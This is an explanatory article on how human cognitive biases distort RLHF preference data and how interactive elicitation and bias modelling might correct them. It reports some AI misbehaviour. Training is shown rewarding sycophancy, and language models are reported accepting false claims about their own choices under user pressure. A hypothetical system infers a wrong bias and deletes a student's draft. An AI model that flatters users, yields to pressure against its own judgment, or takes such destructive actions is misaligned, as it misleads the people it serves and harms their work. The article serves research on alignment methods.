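# Interactive elicitation to counter human cognitive biases in feedback for AI systems

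## How a person's answers become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. People called raters compare outputs, a program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the AI system then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time.

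Some of the mistakes raters make come from cognitive biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge one way for reasons unrelated to what is being judged. If raters favour long answers simply because they are long, a system that learns from them will tend to write long answers.

Elicitation means getting a person to state preferences or judgments that a system can learn from. It is interactive when the next question, or how it is presented, depends on what the person has already said or done. Researchers hope that better questions, and better help in answering them, will keep some of the bias out of the training data.

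### From one comparison to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the chatbot writes two answers. Answer A is two sentences long and correct. Answer B is five paragraphs long and is worded confidently, but it gives the wrong number of days. A rater reads both and clicks on B. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason for choosing B.

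Next the developer fits the reward model to many thousands of such records. The reward model takes in a question and an answer and returns a number, the score. Training adjusts the model so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. For each pair, the usual measure of misfit (the loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's pick. If A and B have equal scores, the click on B produces a loss of 0.69, and training raises B's score relative to A's. If B already leads by 3 points, the loss is only 0.05 and the scores change little. If B trails by 3 points, the loss is 3.05 and the scores change much more. A click that the model gave a low probability therefore changes it more than one it gave a high probability, whether the click reflects the rater's insight or an error.

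In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to raise its expected score. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot, and often repeat the whole cycle. Raters never see most of the answers from this stage, so the training relies on what the reward model learned from clicks like the one on B, and small distortions can grow. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew towards longer answers in the preference data.

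### The standard preference model

A click is a choice and a score is a number, so the developer needs a rule that connects them. Such a rule is a preference model. The standard one is:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(beta × (r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The left-hand side is the probability that the rater picks A. The terms r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, meaning how much the rater values each answer. Beta is the rationality parameter, which expresses how reliably the rater picks the option with the higher reward. The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and it turns a difference of zero into exactly one half. For a reward gap of 1 in favour of A, the formula gives:

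| beta | exp(−beta × 1) | P(A preferred to B) | Expected picks of A per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.622 | 622 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.731 | 731 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 993 |

When beta is zero, the rater picks at random, and as beta grows, the rater's error rate approaches zero. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the common form of the model omits beta, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every rater. Beta is hard to measure because it only multiplies the rewards in the formula, so doubling every reward and halving beta leaves each probability unchanged. To measure it, a researcher needs some questions for which the rewards are already known.

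The formula for pairs is called the Bradley–Terry model. The version for larger sets of options, in which the probability of choosing each option is proportional to exp(beta × reward), is called the Boltzmann model. Both follow from assuming that the rater perceives each reward with random noise added and picks the option that looks best at that moment. The logistic formula is exact if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

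Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose work Kaufmann and colleagues discuss, model unreliability differently. They assume that raters follow the formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. With a gap of 1 and a beta of 1, this lowers the probability of picking A from 0.731 to 0.708. The probability never rises above 0.95, however large the gap, which allows for an occasional careless click on an obvious case.

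All these versions assume that the rater has some valuation of A and B before being asked, and that errors are random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reject the first assumption for many judgments about values.

### Random error and bias

If 100 raters answer the rice question and each has an independent 30% chance of making a random error, about 70 will pick the correct answer, A. In most repetitions the count will fall between 61 and 79, so A wins almost every time. With 10,000 raters, the share will be very close to 70%. When the preference model is used to infer rewards from choices, with beta set to 1, a 70 to 30 split gives a reward gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of A. The ranking is right even though the individual errors remain in the data. Raters also err more often when two answers are close in value, so the error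 rate helps to show how large the gap is.

Now suppose 100 raters value A over B by the same 0.85, but all share a bias towards longer answers that adds 1.25 points to B, the longer one. Each rater then picks A with probability logistic(0.85 − 1.25), or about 0.40. About 60 of the 100 choose B, and the fitted reward model scores B about 0.4 higher than A. With 10,000 raters, about 6,000 would choose B, and the estimate would be more precise but still wrong.

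Adjusting beta cannot fix this. When A has the higher reward, the standard model predicts that A gets more than half of the picks if beta is positive and exactly half if beta is zero. Because the model never predicts that most raters will choose the option they value less, a developer who fits it to these clicks must conclude that raters value B more.

A reward model can learn annotators' bias towards longer answers because it affects thousands of choices in the same way, whereas random errors follow no pattern from one question to the next. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for language generation, warns that well-known biases can mislead all annotators, or a large share of them, at once. Casper and colleagues give the example that annotators asked to pick text that meets certain constraints can come to prefer evasive or empty answers.

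The line between random error and systematic bias is not always clear. Tiredness may cause random slips, but it may also lead a rater to fall back on the same shortcut every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions could distort preference labels in a structured way.

### A predictable error: the Linda problem

The best-known demonstration that people can make the same mistake comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller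 and active in the feminist movement.

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. But 85% of the students chose the second, whereas random guessing would have split them evenly. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this result to representativeness, meaning that people judged how well each statement matched the description of Linda and reported that as its probability. Anyone who knows about this habit can predict which way the answers will go.

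How often people made the error depended on the question and on the person. When the plain statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the combined statement as more likely. When students chose which statement to bet on, 56% chose the combined one. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and used a rating scale, 36% made the error. Practising physicians made the same kind of error despite their medical knowledge. When they ranked a patient's possible symptoms, they placed an unlikely symptom together with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases on average. In a later retest, *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found the error less common when participants could consult one another.

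Some psychologists, including Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, object that many participants may take "probable" to mean "plausible" and so reason well about a different question. If raters answer a question other than the one on the screen, a developer's labels are still wrong in a consistent direction, but the natural remedy to try is clearer wording.

### Biases that affect ratings

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on a later estimate. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10, and 45 when it showed 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A rater scoring an answer out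 of 100 faces a similar pull if they can see that a colleague has just given it 85.

Framing effects occur when people's preferences change because an option is described differently, even though the facts are the same. For example, a rater may accept an answer when told that nine of its ten claims are correct, but reject the same answer when told that one of the ten is false.

Order effects occur when the sequence of questions changes the responses. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, this happens because raters grow familiar with the task, their preferences shift as they work, and their effort varies. A passable answer may score higher after four careless ones than it would have at the start of the day. Position on the screen sometimes matters too, though the Linda result was the same when researchers swapped the two options. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models,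 human annotators showed no significant preference for either position, while the language model GPT-4o generally favored the later one.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what fits an existing belief. A rater who is certain that rice keeps for a week will tend to choose the answer that says so. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that a match with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. Training on these preferences rewards sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already think.

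Raters do prefer long answers, but less strongly than is often assumed. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average. The annotators in *Cheems* favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence takes more words than a vague one, so part of the preference may be sound judgment. A fair test has to separate that judgment from bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this for reward models by using school mathematics questions, which can have both short and long correct answers. Only a difference in reward that comes from length, with correctness held fixed, counts as bias. A rater shows the same bias by picking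 the five-paragraph answer about rice because its length makes it look thorough.

A confident tone has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. Asking raters to mark errors instead of stating a preference is therefore not enough to avoid this bias. The bias probably arises because checking facts takes more effort than noticing tone. A rater in a hurry may not look up how long rice keeps, and may accept an answer that says "exactly" over one that says "usually".

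### Where a designer can act

In passive collection, the developer chooses the pairs of answers in advance, shows them under one set of instructions and counts every choice equally. Nothing a rater does affects what comes next. If a rater has picked the longer answer in nine of the last ten pairs, a passive process still shows the eleventh pair as planned, whereas an interactive process can respond to the pattern. A designer can act at four points.

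An interactive system can choose which answers to have a rater compare. It could show two answers of equal length, one right and one wrong, to find out whether accuracy sways the rater when length doesn't differ. The system can also change how it words the question. Instead of asking "Which answer is better?", it could ask which answer gives the right number of days, and ask about style separately.

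The designer can also decide what help the rater gets. With a link to food-safety guidance, or a note in which a second AI system disputes the number of days in B, the rater can judge the fact nearly as easily as the tone. But a wrong note can itself become an anchor.

After a rater has answered, a developer can still change how much the answer counts. A developer who suspects that length drove a click can give it less weight, for instance by changing beta for each answer, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes. If A and B have equal scores and the rater clicks B, using a beta of 0.2 instead of 1 makes the push towards B a fifth as strong but doesn't change its direction.

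## Errors, noise and preferences made up on the spot

When a developer gives a rater's click less weight because the response's length seems to have driven it, the developer assumes that the rater could have given a better answer. That better answer depends on what produced the click.

The rater may be wrong about a fact. Someone who thinks cooked rice keeps for two weeks will reject a correct answer about how long it keeps, and the better judgment is the one that fits the facts. The rater may also have a settled preference but report it badly. Someone who always wants short answers to kitchen questions might still choose a long one after hours of work, and the better judgment is the one they would have made when rested.

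Sometimes a rater has no preference before the question and forms one from only some of what is on the screen. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. There is no earlier view to judge the answer against, although the rater might have formed a different one after noticing more. A rater may also have no view at all and click only because the page requires it. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, and it is best to record no answer in its place.

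### Three test cases

Suppose a rater gives top marks to a short program meant to compute the average of a list of numbers. The code is tidy and well commented, but it crashes when the list is empty. The rater has made a factual mistake and would probably lower the mark after seeing the crash. The developer can find the mistake by running the program, without a theory of what the rater values.

Harm ratings are harder to classify. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who saw two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and scored one 100 out of 100 for harm and the other 0. The researchers judged that both requests asked for the same thing in different technical words, and they treat the gap as a constructed preference. But the rater may not have known enough about reactors to see that both requests were dangerous, or may have held a firm view and misread one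 of them. A researcher could test this by explaining in plain words what each request would do and then asking again. If the rater now scores both 100, they had misunderstood one of the requests. If the scores still change with the wording, the rater probably has no fixed view.

Sensitivity to wording can act as noise or as bias, and the group averages show which. Of the 91 raters who scored both reactor requests, 24% gave scores more than 30 points apart. Most of the movement was in one direction, so the average fell from 79.6 for one wording to 64.7 for the other. For another pair of prompts, which asked how to find security weaknesses in an app, 22% of 90 raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. The averages were still close, at 48.2 and 49.3, because scores moved in both directions and the changes cancelled out.

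Researchers have used kidney allocation to study moral questions that few people have considered. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, drinking habits before diagnosis and past violent crimes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave people similar choices in ten sessions over two weeks and fitted a model to each session. Models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that people may have changed how they decided.

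A person whose answers change over time may have changed their mind or may be wavering. *Moral Change or Noise?* repeated six scenarios twice within each session, as well as across sessions, with 1,227 participants who passed its attention checks. Someone who gives different answers within one session is probably unsure or inattentive, while someone who is consistent within each session but answers differently a week later may have changed their mind.

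People can also change their minds while answering a single question. In the interviews reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants revised their opinion of whether a feature mattered while they were reasoning about it. Two of them changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. The later answers took in more considerations, which is one reason to trust them more. But the interviewer's question helped to produce them, and a different question, from a person or a language model, might have led to different answers. A developer who replaces the first answer with the second is choosing which kind of reflection counts, and cannot claim to have uncovered a preference that already existed.

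### Asking the same question twice

Survey researchers encountered these problems long before RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Later work found that adding a "don't know" option sharply changes survey results, presumably because many people had been answering without an opinion. People also sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher score.

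Ghafouri and colleagues place RLHF ratings on a spectrum. At one end, non-attitudes carry no information about values. Constructed preferences carry some, because they reflect which considerations influenced the rater. Genuine preferences carry the most. They tend to stay the same when the question is reworded or time passes, and they predict what people do. The paper classifies responses that reflect a measurement failure, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale, separately as measurement artifacts.

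The classification has no separate category for false beliefs about facts. One rater scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. The researchers call this a non-attitude, but the rater may have believed on one of those occasions that the explanation was wrong.

The researchers propose four checks to find out where a response falls. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same value and check whether the answers are consistent. For a choice between two options, the score on the first three checks is the share of repeated questions that the rater answers the same way. Someone clicking at random will score about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, two ratings within 15 points of each other can count as the same.

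A low score on repeated questions does not prove that a rater has no preference. Suppose a rater prefers A but picks it only 75% of the time. The chance that they give the same answer twice is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Over 20 repeated questions of this kind, they will match their earlier answer 12.5 times on average, compared with 10 times for someone clicking at random. But a random clicker will get 13 or more matches about 13% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That number will catch very erratic raters but will often be too small to distinguish a weak preference from none.

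A high score can mislead too. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. The researchers acknowledge that consistency checks will miss this. The basic check is at least cheap. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### How often raters contradict themselves

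Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which the same rater had given scores at least 15 points apart to an identical exchange with the same chatbot. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54. The researchers counted this as a constructed preference because a reader could see the reply as either balanced or evasive.

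The researchers picked these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the percentages do not apply to ratings in general. They classified all 18 unstable scores for greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that someone might hold about such exchanges. The link between small talk and non-attitudes therefore results partly from this choice.

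Estimates of how common contradictions are depend on which pairs researchers count. In PRISM, scores for very similar exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs, but a check of almost 44,000 pairs in the paper's appendix gives 55%. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, where 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, the figure was 36% (240 of 673 pairs). But some of the paired prompts differed in how harmful they were. By the appendix's scoring rule, in 106 of the 240 pairs the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers thought they should.

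The three prompt pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are a better guide. In these, 17% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart, though the equivalence still depends on one researcher's view. The team also ran its own survey on wording, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart. Fifteen participants are too few to estimate how common the effect is.

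### Dropping the inconsistent raters

If unstable answers carry little information, a developer might remove the raters who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on the PluriHarms harm ratings. For each rater, they calculated the variance, or spread, of the scores for prompts on one theme, such as privacy. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scored the prompts on that theme similarly, which the researchers treat as a sign of stable preferences.

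Dropping raters with high ratios changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. The abstract mistakenly presents the gap of over 13 points between the halves as a shift caused by filtering.

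The ratio may also penalise careful raters. One person might score five privacy prompts at 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90, while another scores them at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances would be 14 and 800. If random selections of each person's scores had a variance of 800, the ratios would be about 0.02 and 1. The second person would look inconsistent, but may see that asking where a famous chief executive went to college is less intrusive than asking for a child's school records. A filter based on this ratio could remove people for distinguishing mild cases from serious ones.

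Some of the changed verdicts may also have come from using fewer, different people. In simulations with panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, but it also changed for 11 prompts when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper does not report results for a randomly chosen half, which would have been a useful comparison. The results do show that the choice of raters matters and that this filter shifts the labels towards stricter judgments. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is an open question whether the filter leads to better reward models. Developers also cannot easily screen raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

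### Raters who miss a swapped choice

In a choice-blindness experiment, a researcher secretly replaces the option a person chose with one they rejected and sees whether they object. Participants in a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026) tried this on the comparison task used in RLHF in *Aligning to Illusions*.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain the choice. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One participant chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in answer, which contained factual errors, as "specific and accurate".

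Only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) drew on the swapped answer, so the 91% figure is not the rate at which people adopted it. Another 69 (34.5%) drew on the answer the person had chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% of them showed some awareness of it.

The experiment suggests that asking raters to confirm or justify a choice is a weak check on whether they meant it. It does not show that 91% of RLHF labels are wrong, because the platform had already stored the real choice before the swap.

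Wu then tested 15 language models as replacements for human raters, using 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer, and in the next message the user thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33%. The models resisted it partly by rereading their own explanations. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the rates of three other models also rose significantly. When the user instead applied direct pressure, by calling the other answer much better and asking the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the 13 models with usable data. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

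In the last experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for a small model, and reversing 32.6% halved it for a larger one. But the small model's accuracy at predicting which answer people had chosen fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

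The standard preference model explains why the two measures differ. If 90% of raters choose A over B, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. Reversing 16.3% of the labels lowers A's share to 0.9 × 0.837 + 0.1 × 0.163, or about 0.77, and the gap to 1.21. The gap nearly halves, but A still scores higher, so a test that checks only how the answers rank will show no change.

Errors do more damage in pairs with similar scores. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the small model disagreed with the uncorrupted one on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps led to 23% disagreement, and reversing a random 30% led to about 20%. Raters are also most likely to be unsure about pairs with similar scores.

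Labels carry no information when half of them are reversed. The reward model's ranking then partly followed length, and using it to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random. Its scores for the winning answers still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two, even when the scores are meaningless. A developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

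The experiment did not measure how many real labels are this unreliable. The 50 participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, but some of that disagreement may come from differences in taste.

### Strained raters

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit to test whether working conditions distort preference labels, but offers no direct evidence that they do among RLHF raters. The known cases of sustained psychological strain come mainly from content moderation, where workers spend long periods looking at violent or abusive material. The paper hypothesises that raters under such strain start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

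Its illustrative figures show how a small shift could matter if strain affects 20% of judgments and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those cases. An even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap grows by about 0.12. In an idealised model of the reinforcement learning stage, this multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

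The proposed audit would look for preferences that drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Finding no drift would count against the hypothesis. Testing whether the effect grows with a rater's total exposure would require private company records. Even a clear drift would not settle which ratings should count, because an upset rater may understand better than a calm one what an upset user needs.

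### Whether to correct the answer

The argument for correcting a biased answer has three premises: the rater has a preference behind the answer, the bias has hidden it, and the designer can tell which part of the answer comes from the preference and which from the bias. If all three are true, the correction brings the training data closer to what the rater wants.

The premises are plausible for the tired rater who likes short answers. That person has a settled preference, tiredness explains the unusual click, and the designer can compare that click with the ones from earlier in the day. The person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have no preference to recover. With the kidney choices, a person may have several reasonable views, depending on what they have thought about so far. Telling bias from preference is hard even when a preference exists, because a click on a long answer looks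 the same whether the rater wanted the extra detail or was only impressed by the length. An automatic bias detector has to rely on somebody's view of what the unbiased answer would be.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether the "true" values that a correction is meant to reveal correspond to anything real. They also ask whether correction might discard useful information, and whether someone could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. Together these questions amount to a charge that correction is paternalistic, because the designer overrides what people said in favor of what they supposedly meant.

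A well-meaning designer can still discard information. If a rater scores the reply about Kanye West at 87 and then 54, averaging the scores to 70.5 hides that the rater found the reply good in one way and poor in another. A company that wanted its chatbot to refuse fewer requests could easily disguise that aim by calling its strictest raters overcautious and removing them as biased. Filtering can also favor one side without anyone intending it. In PluriHarms, the consistency filter tended to remove the more permissive raters, although permissiveness wasn't one of its criteria.

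One reply is that developers can correct errors of fact without settling any of this. Anyone who doubts a correction about whether the program crashes on an empty list can run the code. That makes it much harder to pass off an unwelcome opinion as an error. For questions that nobody can test directly, Conitzer and colleagues point to research on voting about facts, which suggests that input from a wider range of people generally gives more accurate answers. This works less well when most people share the same mistake, as they did in the Linda problem.

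The reply applies only to the factual part of a judgment. A rater who knows about the crash may still prefer the tidy program because it is easier to repair. The developer can correct the claim that the code works, but has no similar test for how much readability should count. In the kidney choices, doctors can likewise estimate how many years of life a transplant would add for each patient, but that estimate doesn't determine whether those years should outweigh a longer wait.

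## When a system can tell a bias from a preference

Collecting more clicks cannot show whether raters choose long answers because they prefer them or because they are biased toward length. In the rice example, raters valued the correct answer, A, over B by 0.85 points, but a length bias of 1.25 points meant that they picked A only about 40% of the time. Raters would also pick A about 40% of the time if they had no bias and valued B over A by 0.40 points, or if they valued A over B by 3 points and had a length bias of 3.4. More clicks would only measure that 40% more precisely.

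Identifiability is whether one could distinguish two explanations given unlimited data of the kind available. If not, the developer needs a different kind of data or an assumption that the data cannot test. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have the same difficulty when they infer what people want from their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version of that task, in which a system infers the reward behind observed behaviour.

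### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. To prove this, they simply choose the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour.

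A rater who always picks the longer answer might want long answers and choose perfectly, want short answers and choose wrongly every time, or want nothing in particular and pick the longer answer out of habit. All three explanations fit every choice the rater makes. This ambiguity is worse than the one between doubling the rewards and doubling beta, which doesn't affect the ranking of answers, because it can reverse the ranking. Without some assumption about the planner, for anything an AI system does, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

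Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. Any program that reproduces the rater's behaviour has to contain the information in that behaviour. The explanation that the rater wants exactly what they do adds only a line or two to the program. A realistic explanation adds much more, such as why anchoring seems to affect the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner also turns a realistic explanation into its opposite while adding almost no length.

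The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is very short. The claim that realistic explanations are complex is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

Even rejecting the implausible idea that a rater wants the opposite of everything they choose requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people are likely to want or how sensibly they act that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many such assumptions. But they also disagree about ordinary cases. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Davey (2018) reports Owain Evans's example of someone who promises to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party.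 That could be a lapse, or it could show that the person values living for the moment.

### Assuming the bias

The standard preference model makes the usual assumption that people choose well apart from random noise. This assumption can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off time, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

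When people err in a consistent direction, a designer can build the error into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value with the first short delay and less with each further one. Suppose a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 today. Thirty days earlier, the two payments are worth about $3.44 and $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

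In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. A program that infers preferences from such behavior tests many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise. It calculates how likely the observed path would be under each combination and raises the probability of those that fit. When a person chose donuts twice and the cafe once, by the longer route, the program gave a 0.59 probability that they preferred the cafe. A model without discounting inferred that they preferred donuts.

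Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is possible. Evans and colleagues used human judgment as the standard because the diners were imaginary and had no real preferences to check against. Their test therefore shows that the program shares some of people's normative assumptions. Some ambiguity also remained within the model, because a detour like Beth's fits both someone avoiding temptation and someone heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed.

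Researchers still use this approach. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a language model's preferences together with its discounting, its tendency to repeat itself and its occasional lapses. If the system models a bias correctly, that bias can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an over-optimistic person takes a risk that reveals which of two rewards they want.

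A system that assumes the wrong bias can make strange errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that could explain this only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

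### Learning the bias

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough, because someone who always does the opposite of what they want is also consistent, so they added one of two assumptions. In one version, they assumed the system knew the person's reward on some tasks, so it could learn the planner there and use it to infer the rewards elsewhere. In the other, they assumed the person was close to optimal, so the system started with a planner trained to act optimally and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

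The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The 12 types of people differed in their biases and in whether their behavior included random noise. The score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward.

| Method, using a neural network as the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
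| Assume the person is rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with neither aid | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. That method was the best at predicting what the simulated people would do next, so a developer who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen it, even though the reward it inferred was almost worthless. For an optimal person on grids with rearranged walls, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, against 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

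The learned neural planners also did worse than an exact planning formula when the person was optimal, scoring between 86% and 89% compared with the formula's 98.1%. But the formula's score fell to 8.7% when the person's moves included random noise that it didn't allow for. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need something between a fixed bias model and a fully learned one. In a later interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said he now mostly favoured the simple noisy model, although he expected it to treat systematic mistakes as preferences.

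Filan suggested lottery tickets as a realistic example of rewards that could be known exactly. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who weighs chances correctly. This is also an assumption about rationality, though a much narrower one.

### A biased user who looks unbiased

Armstrong and Mindermann allowed any planner, but *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains even when the observer knows almost everything about how the person decides. Its setting is a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options with unknown success rates.

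In a simple example, someone cooks each evening from one of two cookbooks. Each recipe either works or fails, and over time the cook learns which book is more reliable. The observer, an AI system, sees which book the cook picks but not how dinner turned out or what the cook thought of it. The setup excludes the cook's own reports partly because a system that learns from them may become sycophantic. Every cook in this setup wants recipes that work, so the observer has to find out whether the choices reflect the books' real success rates or distorted impressions of them.

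The cook's belief about each book works like a tally of successes and failures that starts with a few imaginary results. Before each choice, the cook randomly draws a plausible success rate for each book from these beliefs and uses the book with the higher rate. This method, called Thompson sampling, keeps giving little-tried options a chance because their draws vary widely.

A static bias distorts what the cook perceives in the same way every time, whatever the cook expects. Let u be the chance of perceiving a success as a success, and v the chance of perceiving a failure as a success. An option with true success rate μ then seems to succeed at the rate:

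ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

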